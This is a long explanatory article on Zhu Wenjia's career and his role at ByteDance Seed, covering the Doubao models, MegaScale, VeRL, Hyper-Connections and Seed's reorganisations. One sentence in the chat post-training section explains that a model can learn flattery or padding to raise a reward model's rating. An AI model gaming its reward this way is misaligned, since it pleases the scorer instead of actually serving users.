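# Zhu Wenjia's leadership of ByteDance Seed, from its founding in 2023

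## Zhu's career before large models: Baidu, Toutiao and TikTok

Zhu Wenjia (朱文佳) is an engineer and manager at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. He was the first head of Seed, the research team that ByteDance set up in 2023 to build foundation models, the large, general-purpose AI models that its products run on. Seed now has about 1,000 people, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a December 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). Zhu no longer heads Seed; since August 2026 he has led its department for consumer chat models.

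Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in 2012 after working mostly at start-ups, including a travel search engine and a property search site. Around the end of 2011 he had the idea of an app that would give readers information based on their interests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Who Zhang Yiming is and how he grew ByteDance and TikTok*. The app became Jinri Toutiao ("today's headlines"), or Toutiao for short. Two short-video apps followed, Douyin for China and TikTok for other countries. Liang Rubo took over from Zhang as chief executive in 2021.

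All three apps depend on recommendation systems, which choose what a person sees next without waiting for a request. For each candidate article or video, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to open, finish or share it, based on what that user and similar users did before. The software shows the items with the highest estimates, records what the user does, and uses the record to correct the model. Toutiao had unusually little other information about its users. Hariharan (2017), who disclosed a personal investment in the company, pointed out that it built its feed without a network of friends, purchase history or stated preferences.

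Search engines also rank items, but they start from a query. In a job notice for its search team, TikTok says recommendation passively infers what users want, while people who search express it more precisely.

Until the end of 2022, Zhu's known jobs were all in search, recommendation and running apps. A large language model is a different kind of program. It predicts the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers train it in two stages. In pre-training, by far the larger stage, the model learns to make these predictions from an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers shape the model for reasoning, conversation or other tasks, for instance by showing it good answers and rewarding better attempts over worse ones.

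### From Baidu to Toutiao

Zhu came from Baidu, which runs China's dominant search engine. Several news reports say only that he used to work there. Pandaily's *ByteDance Joins China’s Large Language Model R&D Boom Driven by ChatGPT*, from early 2023, says he was chief architect of Baidu's search department, but gives no dates for the job and names no system that he built. He may not have been the only person to hold that title, since KrASIA's *Two ex-Baidu executives join ByteDance's search engine effort* describes another ByteDance recruit, Tan Dai, as a former chief architect of Baidu's search arm.

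Zhu joined ByteDance in 2015 and worked on Toutiao, where he had a reputation as an excellent algorithm expert, according to Pandaily. The app was then about three years old. In a December 2026 speech, he credited the first version of its recommendation engine to ByteDance's founding team, who taught themselves how to write one, according to the point-by-point summary in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026).

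It is much harder to say what he personally changed in the engine over the next four years. Journalists describe him as a recommendation expert and, later, Toutiao's chief technology officer, but do not connect him with any particular algorithm. Toutiao grew to more than 120 million daily users in China by October 2017, according to Hariharan's figures, but many engineers worked on the app, so its growth does not show what Zhu himself contributed.

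### Running Toutiao

In June 2019 ByteDance changed the leadership of its two main Chinese apps. Tony Xu of the technology site TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, wrote that Zhu Wenjia would lead the Toutiao app and report to the chief executive of the Toutiao company. Zhu Jun, co-founder of the video app Musical.ly, would lead Douyin and TikTok. Xu thought a technical expert in charge might find new growth for Toutiao, which ran on algorithms.

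Zhu became Toutiao's chief executive that autumn. His predecessor, Chen Lin, was reportedly leaving to concentrate on newer products such as the social apps Duoshan and Feiliao and the office tool Lark. By September, Zhu was reportedly answering directly to Zhang Yiming. In November, he spoke for the first time as chief executive, at the company's Shengji Conference. He said that Toutiao aimed to become a general information platform that would connect its users with "a bigger world", Wency Chen reported in *ByteDance's Toutiao welcomes new CEO following management reshuffle* for the business site KrASIA. He said it would do this through richer content and more distribution channels.

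The newest of those channels was Toutiao Search. *ByteDance Quietly Launches Search Engine, Challenging Baidu* (Fang, 2019) reported that ByteDance had released it that August with little publicity, days after a recruitment advertisement hinted at a general search engine. So one of Zhu's first tasks as chief executive was to promote a competitor to Baidu, his former employer.

Toutiao's user figures explain why it wanted new channels. The research firm QuestMobile put the app at around 120 million daily users in August 2019, with little growth that year. Hariharan had given nearly the same number two years earlier, and *(AI) Content is King?*, an essay on a Harvard website, gave it again for 2018, along with an average of 74 minutes a day per user. These counts come from different sources and are not strictly comparable, but it looks as if Toutiao had stopped growing well before Zhu took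 charge. Douyin and TikTok, which were newer and growing faster, had reached 320 million daily users in July 2019 by ByteDance's own count.

Later that November, Zhu gave a second speech, about search alone, at a technology conference in Beijing. *ByteDance's Toutiao on mission to build next generation's search engine* (Chen, 2019) reports his argument. He said that desktop-era search engines, including Google, help people find what others have put on the open web but produce no information themselves. People had since grown used to searching inside the services that hold the material, such as YouTube, the video site Bilibili or the messaging app WeChat, with its millions of published articles. Zhu placed Toutiao Search in this second generation. He said Toutiao had 1.6 million creators who added 600,000 posts a day, and that people opened or watched those posts more than 5 billion times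 daily. That is about forty items per person per day, based on QuestMobile's count of users.

He spoke only briefly about the technology. He said that natural language processing (software that works with human language) and deep learning could make search more accurate and open up new uses for it. He also said that Toutiao was developing a search architecture unlike any other company's, but gave no details that would let an outsider check this.

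KrASIA introduced Zhu as the man behind ByteDance's search effort, which he oversaw as head of Toutiao. Li Chenggang led the engineering. He built ByteDance's search system from scratch and later ran the technical side of both Toutiao's web search and TikTok's video search, according to 雷峰网's September 2026 article *独家解读丨字节 Seed 大调整，分支背后谁在操盘？*

ByteDance turned Toutiao Search into a separate app in February 2020 and hired two more senior people from Baidu after their non-compete agreements expired, but KrASIA still described it that year as struggling for a foothold in the Chinese search market. In September 2020, 36氪研究院's market study *2020年中国泛资讯行业研究报告* described Toutiao much as Zhu had, as a general information platform that combined recommendation, search and trending topics. It concluded that Chinese information apps had run out of new users to win and were competing for people's time.

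Also in 2020, ByteDance put its China business under one chief executive, Kelly Zhang, who had previously headed Douyin. KrASIA reported that her division covered Douyin, search and Toutiao, the app that Zhu ran.

### TikTok, and the question of Douyin

In February 2021, Yang and Goh reported for Reuters that ByteDance planned to move Zhu to Singapore as TikTok's global head of research and development. The job would be TikTok's first senior role in research and development. Zhu would oversee the app's product and technology, including its recommendation algorithms. He would rank equally with TikTok's interim head, Vanessa Pappas, and like her would answer directly to Zhang Yiming.

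Before Zhu's appointment, the Trump administration had pressed ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and Kevin Mayer, a former Disney executive, had resigned as TikTok's chief executive the previous August after three months in the job. Reuters reported the appointment, citing two anonymous sources, and other outlets repeated its report. ByteDance declined to comment. There is little reason to doubt the report, since Pandaily still described Zhu as TikTok's head of product technology two years later.

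By then Zhu no longer reported directly to the head of ByteDance, though his work was much the same. Shou Zi Chew became TikTok's chief executive in 2021, and Zhu reported to him, according to Pandaily. Chew reports to Liang Rubo, according to Osawa and Huang's organisation chart in *ByteDance*.

Zhu's 2021 appointment probably did not involve running the TikTok algorithm day to day, at least in the later part of his time there. In April 2022 ByteDance hired Chen Zhijie, another Baidu veteran, as a senior technical director to lead TikTok's recommendation algorithm and data science teams, as TechNode (2024) reported when Chen was about to leave. Zhu had a wider role and was less directly involved with the code. None of these accounts measures whether, or how much, TikTok's recommendations improved under him.

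Reports from the time do not show that Zhu Wenjia ever ran recommendation for Douyin. His documented posts were at Toutiao and TikTok. In the 2019 reshuffle, Douyin went to Zhu Jun, whose shared surname makes the two easy to confuse. When Zhu Wenjia moved to TikTok in 2021, ByteDance managed TikTok's international operations separately from Douyin, which Kelly Zhang supervised, according to Feng in *ByteDance said to appoint new R&D head at TikTok*.

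More recently, some machine-generated profiles have also confused Zhu with Wu Yonghui, who joined Seed in February 2025, by calling Zhu a former Google DeepMind researcher. Yicai's *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui* identified Wu as a former vice-president of DeepMind, Google's AI research arm.

### What ranking has in common with building language models

Some of Zhu's earlier experience clearly carried over to large models, and data is the best-documented example. A search company has to collect vast numbers of documents, clean them and decide which to keep, and pre-training a language model requires much the same work. ByteDance acted on this similarity in August 2026, when it merged its scattered pre-training data teams into one department under Li Chenggang, the engineer who had built its search system. Zhu said in his December 2026 speech that Seed puts heavy resources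 into its own data pipelines (the software that gathers and processes training material) and into learning how to construct and filter data.

Toutiao had five billion views a day, so its engineers could quickly find out whether a change to the ranking had made people read more or less. Zhu wants a comparable signal from model training. He told the same audience that one popular shortcut in post-training is harmful partly because it leaves a team unable to tell how good its pre-training was.

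Chat products also share some aims with search and recommendation. According to 雷峰网's September article, the consumer chat department Zhu now leads works on answering search questions, personalisation, and the quality and safety of conversation, while keeping down the cost of running the model.

The evidence is weaker for training at scale. ByteDance now prefers candidates for some recommendation jobs to have experience in scaling up models, and it lists large ranking models and high-performance computing among its research directions in search. On his personal page, Gong, an engineering director at TikTok, treats search, recommendation and AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) as forms of one problem: working out what a user wants under uncertainty. But all of this describes the fields after language models had entered them, so it is little evidence of what a ranking engineer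 knew in 2019.

Some of Zhu's earlier experience did not carry over to language models. A ranking system picks from what people have already made, as Zhu said of search engines in 2019, whereas a language model has to compose its answer. The work also goes wrong in different ways, because a large pre-training run depends on data, algorithms and computing systems from many teams, and a fault in any of them can disrupt the whole run. In the second half of 2025, instability delayed the training of a new model in the Doubao family, which powers ByteDance's chatbot, and several teams spent about three months on the problem, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost cited by 雷峰网.

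Zhu went from search ranking into management and lacked Wu's experience with language models. During nearly 17 years at Google, Wu also worked on search ranking, then moved to neural machine translation and later to large language models.

ByteDance's own history also suggests that skill in ranking does not lead naturally to language models. The company had built a very large recommendation business and had run a research group, AI Lab, since 2016, but it was not early to large language models. Much of the lab's work served existing apps. By LatePost's count, about 100 people there worked on language before 2023, and only about ten of them studied large language models. The rest worked on translation and product improvement. When ByteDance began in earnest at the start of 2023, the search department led a language model team of about ten people, whose head reported to Zhu.

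## Founding Seed and launching the Doubao models, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2023 ByteDance had an image-model team as well as the small language team in its search department. The image team belonged to a group called Intelligent Creation, inside the department for product development and engineering architecture. Its head also reported to Zhu, who kept his post at TikTok, according to Pandaily, which cited a report by 36Kr. TechNode, citing the same report, wrote that ByteDance had appointed Zhu to oversee the two teams. It called him TikTok's head of "search and development", probably a mistake for research and development.

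The search department, AI Lab and the applied machine learning group all lent staff to the language project. ByteDance wanted the model for its search and advertising businesses and hoped to launch it by midyear. The project's head told 36Kr that the work was still at a very early stage.

Zhu, a manager from the product side, was not the obvious choice to lead the new work, because ByteDance already had a senior language researcher, Li Hang. In a January interview with ACM (2023), the computer scientists' association, Li said he had just become ByteDance's head of research and was leading its teams for natural language processing, robotics and other fields. Nobody has publicly explained the decision to choose Zhu, but the plan to use the model in search may have been a factor.

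Two reported recruits followed. One was Yang Hongxia, who had led the team behind M6, an Alibaba model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The TechNode reporter Cheyenne Dong, citing 36Kr, wrote that she would lead AI Lab and build ByteDance's language model, and that she would probably report to a vice-president, Yang Zhenyuan. But in the same article, Dong wrote that Zhu oversaw the language and image teams. Perhaps there were two efforts for a while, since ByteDance, according to 雷峰网, habitually lets several teams try different technical routes and decides later which to fund. Or perhaps 36Kr's source described a plan that later changed. It is unclear whether Yang Hongxia ever worked under Zhu.

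Tech Planet reported that Lu You, the head of Douyin's social business, had moved to a job under Zhu, according to TechNode. ByteDance had not confirmed the move. Lu's background was in products. By then ByteDance was developing a chatbot and a text-to-image assistant.

### Seed for models, Flow for applications

Sources differ on when these teams became Seed. ByteDance Seed (2025) gives only the year 2023 on its GitHub page. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* gives early 2023. Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* dates the creation of Seed and Flow as top-level units to the end of 2023, and other accounts date Seed's promotion to early 2024. 雷峰网, writing three years later, describes Seed as an independent department from 2023 but doesn't give a month.

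Most of these dates fit together if the project began in early 2023 and ByteDance raised it to the same level as Douyin about a year later. It seems less likely that the project was independent from the start, since in February 2023 the language team was about ten people under the search department.

Flow, the department for AI applications, became publicly known in November 2023. *China’s ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications* (Liao and Zhu, 2023) listed two chatbots as Flow's first products, Doubao for China and Cici for other countries. Flow built its products with models that Seed trained. The cloud business, Volcano Engine, had already said it would not develop models. *ByteDance’s Cloud Computing Unit Volcano Engine* (Lv, 2023) reported that the unit's president, Tan Dai, said in April that it would supply computing power and related services to companies that built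 models.

At first Zhu headed both the large-model team and Flow's business side, according to ChainCatcher's *ByteDance has established a new AI department called Flow* (2023), which cited 36Kr. The same report named the vice-president Hong Dingkun as Flow's technical head. Zhu Jun, the Musical.ly co-founder, ran Flow's product line, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D* in early 2024.

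Later accounts put Zhu Jun in charge of the whole Flow department. TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* says he had been responsible for Flow since March 2023, but the text is a rough translation that renders Doubao as "bean bun", and the date is months before the first reports that Flow existed. It is unclear when Zhu Wenjia gave up his role at Flow or when he left TikTok. In early 2024, South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance* still called him TikTok's tech lead, but reported that he had shifted his responsibilities towards AI.

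Other people led the research. ByteDance's recruitment page, *Top Seed Talent Program*, lists Xiang Liang as head of both applied machine learning and the Doubao Foundation team. Xiang worked on video understanding in AI Lab and then ran recommendation before joining applied machine learning in 2021. The company credits him with leading its work on AI algorithms and engineering. Li Chenggang, the engineer who built ByteDance's search system, led language model pre-training. Jiashi Feng, a former assistant professor at the National University of Singapore, led vision research.

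ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, also helped Zhu recruit. From the last quarter of 2023 he often met AI researchers himself, including doctoral students, according to a LatePost report cited by 雷峰网. In 2024 ByteDance began offering some new PhDs at least a million yuan a year. It also hired Jiang Lu, who had worked on video generation at Google, and Zhou Chang, a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models.

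### The Doubao app and the Doubao models

ByteDance launched the Doubao app in August 2023, after Baidu and Alibaba released their chatbots in March and April. The model behind the app was then called Skylark (云雀). In December the company was also preparing a platform for users to build their own chatbots, according to an internal memo that Feng saw and reported on in *TikTok owner ByteDance joins generative AI frenzy with service for chatbot development*.

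That same month The Verge reported that ByteDance had violated OpenAI's terms of service by using OpenAI's technology to train its own chatbot model, called Project Seed internally. OpenAI then suspended ByteDance's account (Lim, 2024, *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*). ByteDance said it had removed GPT-generated data from its training material around mid-2023. In his December 2026 speech, Zhu publicly rejected distillation, the practice of training on a stronger model's outputs, so his team's early practice may have differed from his later position.

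The Doubao app had 2 million monthly users in December 2023 and twice as many in January, according to Tech Planet's unnamed sources. In May 2024 ByteDance said the app had 26 million monthly users across phones and computers. The research firm Sensor Tower, which counted only iOS, found more than 4 million monthly users, and almost 9 million downloads in the year to April against 8 million for Baidu's Ernie. Zhang (2024) reported both ByteDance's and Sensor Tower's figures in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*. Nine months after its launch, Doubao was ahead of Ernie in iOS downloads by Sensor Tower's count.

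On 15 May 2024 Volcano Engine began selling access to the models, now also called Doubao. For the main model, it charged 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 0.002 yuan per 1,000 tokens of output. ByteDance said the input price was 99.3% below the industry's, which implies a comparison price of about 0.12 yuan per 1,000 tokens. Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices within a week.

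In September, Volcano Engine added two video models, PixelDance and Seaweed. Separate groups developed them using different technical approaches. Zeng Yan and her colleagues in AI Lab worked on PixelDance, and Jiang Lu joined the work on Seaweed. A model that interprets images followed in December, priced at 0.003 yuan per 1,000 input tokens. By then, according to ByteDance, the Doubao models were processing more than 4 trillion tokens a day, up from 120 billion in May.

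The Doubao app had about 60 million monthly users in November 2024, more than any other Chinese chatbot, according to the tracking site Aicpb. By the start of 2026, the Chinese press was reporting more than 100 million daily users.

### MegaScale: keeping 12,000 chips busy

In his December 2026 speech, reproduced in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (Wang, 2026), Zhu named three projects from these years as examples of original work on computing efficiency. The oldest is a training system described in *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

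A model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit on one GPU, the type of chip used for training. Engineers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work. They run copies of the model on different data, put successive layers on different chips, and split single large calculations between chips. The chips have to exchange results all the time, and a chip that is waiting for data computes nothing. The usual measure of this loss is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU):

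MFU = actual training throughput ÷ throughput if every chip ran at its theoretical peak

MegaScale's main remedy is to communicate and compute at the same time. For instance, it cuts a large matrix multiplication into chunks and transfers data for one chunk while the chips work on another. The team also changed the transformer, the design behind most language models. Each layer normally runs an attention step, which draws information from other words, then passes the result to a second network. In MegaScale's version, both take the same input and run in parallel.

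MegaScale reached an MFU of 55.2% when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, compared with 41.2% for the open-source system Megatron-LM. This cut the time needed to train on 300 billion tokens from 2.37 days to 1.75. A rough calculation gives a similar MFU. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so MegaScale's 1.98 million tokens a second required about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is 54% of the theoretical peak for that many Nvidia Ampere GPUs, which is about 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

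Some of the gain came from changes to the model's design rather than better systems engineering. In a smaller test on 256 GPUs, MFU rose from 47.7% to 65.3%, and two design changes accounted for 5.6 of those 17.6 points. Jiang and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model learned about as well with these changes as without them, but they did not repeat the comparison at full size.

Reliability mattered as much as speed. One production run on more than 10,000 GPUs lasted several weeks and restarted over 100 times. The software found and fixed more than 90% of the faults automatically, usually detecting them in under ten minutes. Some causes were obscure, such as a few machines that were about 10% slower than the rest and delayed the whole run, and irregular memory clean-up in the code that made chips wait for one another.

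Researchers at ByteDance and Peking University, including Xiang Liang, wrote the paper. Zhu was not a co-author, but they thank him and Zhenyuan Yang in the acknowledgements for "thorough feedback" on earlier drafts. ByteDance had been building AI clusters for years before it gave Zhu this job, and he inherited much of that experience. Its engineers have since extended the system to models that handle more than text, in *MegaScale-Omni* (2026).

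### VeRL: reinforcement learning with several models at once

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. The most common version that *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes needs four language models. An actor generates the answers, a reward model scores them, a critic estimates the expected score, and a reference model is a fixed copy to compare the actor with. The system then updates the actor and the critic and repeats the cycle.

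Each of the four models may be spread over many GPUs, which have to be coordinated. One central program is easy to write and change, but it is slow if it has to direct every operation on every GPU. Giving each GPU its own controller is fast, but a small change to the algorithm means rewriting code in many places. HybridFlow, which ByteDance released as VeRL, uses a central program only for traffic between models and leaves the work inside each model to local controllers. With HybridFlow, a standard algorithm takes eight lines of code.

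The second idea speeds up the actor's switches between writing and learning. Learning works best with the model cut into many pieces, while writing is often faster with fewer pieces and more copies, so each switch requires moving the model's parameters. If each GPU holds a quarter of the model during learning and needs half of it for writing, a simple method collects the whole model on every GPU and discards the rest. HybridFlow arranges the GPUs so that each one already holds part of the half it needs and fetches only the missing quarter. For 70-billion-parameter models, this cut the switching time by up to 89.1%.

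HybridFlow processed between 1.53 and 20.57 times as many tokens per second as three rival systems in tests on up to 128 GPUs. The highest figure overstates its advantage because it comes from a comparison with NeMo-Aligner, which lacked a standard technique for reusing earlier calculations when generating text. With the standard algorithm, HybridFlow's average speedup was 3.67 times over DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times over OpenRLHF.

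Sheng and colleagues, from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, also pointed out that a program that runs code or checks a mathematical answer could replace the reward model. Developers have since trained many reasoning models this way. The paper does not connect Zhu with the design.

### Hyper-Connections: several streams through one model

The third project changed the model itself. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector of numbers and passes the sum on:

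x′ = x + F(x)

This shortcut, a residual connection, helps the training signal reach the early layers of a deep network. But it has a cost. In one common variant, neighbouring deep layers end up with very similar contents, so extra layers add little. The other common variant reduces that problem but weakens the training signal again. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, compare the two problems to the ends of a seesaw. (The first author is Defa Zhu. Zhu Wenjia is not among the eight authors, all of them from Seed's foundation-model team.)

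Their answer is to keep n running vectors, h₁ to hₙ, in place of one. Each layer does two things:

- It reads a weighted mix of the streams: u = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ
- It updates every stream j with its output and a mix of the old streams: hⱼ′ = bⱼF(u) + r₁ⱼh₁ + … + rₙⱼhₙ

The model learns the weights a, b and r during training, and in the dynamic version they also vary with the input. The computationally heavy part, F, still runs only once per layer, so the method adds very little computation, about 0.15% per token in a model with about 7 billion parameters.

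A single stream with learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary design. Four streams did clearly better, and eight added little more. The best result came from a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here 1.3 billion out of 7 billion). It converged 1.8 times faster than the same model with residual connections and scored 47.8 instead of 41.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A conventional 7-billion-parameter model improved much less, with its average score across tasks rising from 70.1 to 71.0. These models are small, and the results don't show how much the method helped the much larger ones behind the Doubao app.

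Other researchers have kept building on it. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), a later version called mHC constrains the design to stabilise signals as they pass through many layers, which suggests that free mixing can make signals unstable in deep models. *GHC* (2026) extends the method again. Zhu noted in his speech that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had proposed mHC and used it in its V4 model.

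One later model report, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025), lists Zhu among many contributors, in alphabetical order and outside the core group, without describing what he did.

### Liang Rubo's complaint and Doubao's lead

On 30 January 2024, Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, told an all-hands meeting that staff were "not sensitive enough to external changes". According to NetEase, he said GPT had not come up in the company's half-yearly technical reviews until 2023, although OpenAI had released the first version in 2018. He warned that slowness could make ByteDance a "mediocre organization".

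His example is about the years before Zhu had the job. Zhu was then a senior technical manager at Toutiao and TikTok, so he may share some of the blame, but no report of the speech singles him out. The delay after Zhu's appointment was shorter. His teams took about half a year to release a chatbot, four or five months after Baidu and Alibaba released theirs.

By the end of 2024 ByteDance had more than made up for this in users. Its user numbers are good evidence about the product but weaker evidence about the models, because Flow's designers built the app, ByteDance could promote it to hundreds of millions of people on Douyin, and most Chinese chatbots were free. In May 2024, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts wrote that the crowd of young start-ups showed the sector's "low barrier to entry". ByteDance itself said early in 2024 that its video tool Boximator had "a big gap" to close with the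 leading models in image quality, fidelity and duration.

Liang set three AI objectives for the first quarter of 2024: hiring more talent, improving the organisation and strengthening basic research. He was evidently still working on them a year later, when he hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead foundation research and had him report directly to the chief executive instead of to Zhu.

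## From head of Seed to reporting to Wu Yonghui, 2025–2026

Zhu's position at Seed changed three times between February 2025 and August 2026. Only the first change rests on a statement from ByteDance.

| Date | Zhu's job | Zhu answers to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until February 2025 | Head of Seed | Liang Rubo | Press reports and ByteDance's later statement |
| February 2025 | Model applications | Liang Rubo | ByteDance's statement |
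| October 2025 | Model applications | Wu Yonghui | Press accounts from late 2026, no source given |
| August 2026 | Post-training for consumer chat | Wu Yonghui | Press reports, no named source |

### February 2025: Wu takes over research

Before Wu arrived, the leaders of Seed's research groups reported to Zhu. Wu reported directly to Liang from the start, and several of those leaders began reporting to Wu. The South China Morning Post named three: Li Hang, the head of research; Xiang Liang, the leader of the Doubao Foundation team; and Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the start-up 01.AI who had joined ByteDance in 2024. The newspaper's sources were employees who could see the reporting lines in an internal system but may not have known the reasons for the changes.

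ByteDance confirmed the division of work when a Chinese outlet asked. Wu would focus on basic research and Zhu on applying the models, and both would stay in Seed and report to Liang, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head*.

Reports differed on who was then head of Seed. The insiders cited by Pandaily said that Wu would replace Zhu. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, wrote that Zhu still led the team and that Wu's job was like a chief scientist's, in charge of infrastructure and algorithm design. 雷峰网 later described the two men as joint heads. In any case, Zhu no longer managed Xiang, whose group built the main model.

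### October 2025: Zhu reports to Wu

Wu began by talking one-on-one with more than 100 of Seed's core researchers. He found many talented people but poor cooperation between their groups, according to a LatePost report cited by 雷峰网. During 2025 he sorted the research into three tiers: long-term exploration, the next generation of models, and the training and delivery of current ones. He also pressed groups to share data and code. Some teams that had met only once every three months began to report monthly, and some core teams talked roughly every two weeks.

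In October 2025 Zhu stopped reporting to Liang and began reporting to Wu, who had been his equal. Zhu's work on applications stayed the same, but Wu now oversaw both research and applications.

The date of Zhu's move comes from two accounts written about a year later, Tech商业's *字节Seed大重组* (October 2026) and 雷峰网's December article. Neither gives a source for it or explains why the company made the change. TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (November 2025) described Wu as having joined to lead Seed, but it was referring to his arrival early that year, so it does not help to date Zhu's move.

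### August 2026: one of four departments

Early in August 2026, 陈 and 高 (2026), in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型*, reported for LatePost that Seed was redividing responsibilities and resources to prepare for a much larger model. Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) listed four new departments:

- **Pretrain Data**, under Li Chenggang, prepares text, code, images and speech for pre-training.
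- **Horizon RL**, under Tang Shengyu, uses reinforcement learning to raise the models' general ability.
- **Product Posttrain-Work**, under Qin Yujia, adapts models for business customers, office work and tasks with several steps.
- **Product Posttrain-Chat**, under Zhu, adapts models for conversation in consumer products.

According to a machine-translated news brief on the trading site Webull, Seed kept Zhu's Application team as a department under a new name, and all four department heads report to Wu.

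The new name suggests a narrower job than the one ByteDance gave Zhu in February 2025, when it put him in charge of applying models in general. Qin's department now handles business uses and the models that carry out tasks inside Doubao and Dola, its overseas version. It is unclear how much of this Zhu's team had done before. Qin now ranked alongside a former chief executive of Toutiao, though he had joined ByteDance only in July 2024, through its recruitment programme for new researchers. He had worked on software that operates a computer by reading the screen.

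### What post-training for chat involves

A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question, it may answer or add more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training for chat makes it answer reliably and in a way people like.

In the usual method, developers first train the model on sample conversations with good replies. Then they collect pairs of replies to the same message, and people or another model choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its ratings then guide reinforcement learning, as in VeRL. A common form of the score for each reply is:

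score = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)]

x is the user's message, y is the reply, and r is the reward model's rating. π is the probability the current model gives to that reply, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage began. The second term penalizes drifting away from the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model can learn tricks, such as flattery or padding, that raise the reward model's rating but don't please people.

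A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't easily check whether a reply is tactful or too long. Work on chat therefore depends more on human judgement and user tests, which ties it closely to the product. By contrast, the Horizon research described on Seed's *LLM* page aims to solve complex problems that people cannot yet solve.

Zhu's department works with the Doubao product team. It turns Seed's base model into small models that the app uses directly, according to DoNews's *消息称豆包开始收缩对话团队* (2026), a summary of a LatePost report. Size matters because every reply uses computing power and Doubao has more than 200 million daily users. Several small models used to share the conversations, until the post-training team merged them into one around June 2026. Such a merger needs care because training that improves one skill can weaken another, so developers have to retest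 old skills whenever they add a new one.

### A smaller chat team

That LatePost report, *2亿日活之后，豆包开始收缩对话团队* ("After 200 million daily users, Doubao begins to shrink its conversation team"), appeared on 22 September 2026. It mainly covered a different group, the general Session team, which works on chat strategy and evaluation on the product side. Doubao's head, Zhao Qi, was reportedly responsible for the cuts to that team.

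According to DoNews, Zhu's department was also shrinking because the business needed less from it, and some of its staff had moved to Horizon RL and to Qin's department. The person responsible for merging the chat models had changed twice within a month. The summary doesn't give the headcount of Zhu's department before or after it shrank.

The figures for the Session team are disputed. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) relayed LatePost's estimate that a team of about 50 would lose half its people, but 字母榜's *“豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026) gave LatePost's figure as a third. The Paper's *豆包对话团队砍掉一半？豆包回应* (2026) reported that Doubao's head of public relations, Liu Xing, denied that there were layoffs and said that the team had fewer than 50 people, that the change affected 11 of them and that three had left. 字母榜 noted that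 Liu did not respond directly to the claims about Zhu's department. Those claims still come only from LatePost's reporting.

字母榜 connects the cuts with a wider industry shift in which developers compete mainly over agents for coding and office work, and better conversation comes as a side benefit of each new model. LatePost added that chat products were proving hard to make money from. Zhu's work therefore affects a very large number of users, but in an area that has become less of a priority.

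His department lost more people in October. On the 13th, The Paper reported an internal email announcing a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin, who had been responsible for calibrating the Doubao models, would lead it and report to Wu. Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the Chat team would join him, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). "Chat team" almost certainly means Zhu's department, though the reports do not name him. They also do not give the number of people who moved.

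Alignment here means making a model act as people intend and within safety limits. The new department writes rules for how models should behave, trains models to follow them, tests for dangerous abilities and monitors risks after release. Its tasks include preventing models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The email also promised more work with outside researchers and independent evaluators, Yicai Global reported in *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

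In *字节Seed单设安全部门*, 郑嘉意 (2026) points out a large gap in ByteDance's disclosures, which don't specify whether the department can demand more tests or stop a release. 郑 thinks ByteDance may have moved chat staff partly to bring safety tests closer to training and product launches. Yan's department is separate from the company-wide data and safety department under former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei, which TechNode described in August in *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026).

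### Did DeepSeek cost Zhu control of Seed?

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By the end of the month DeepSeek's app had more daily users than ByteDance's Doubao, according to QuestMobile figures in the South China Morning Post. Within weeks, the leaders of Zhu's main research groups no longer reported to him. The newspaper presented ByteDance's changes as a response to pressure from DeepSeek.

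R1 also drew attention to a kind of model that others had pursued earlier. Zhu said in December 2026 that in the second half of 2024 the leading labs were already betting on test-time compute, which means giving a model more computation while it works on an answer (Shanghai Securities News, *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑*, 2026). Zhu was running Seed then, so he shares the responsibility if it was slow to follow. Wu's finding about poor cooperation also counts against Zhu, although ByteDance had long encouraged teams to work on rival approaches, and the finding is a successor's view of what he inherited.

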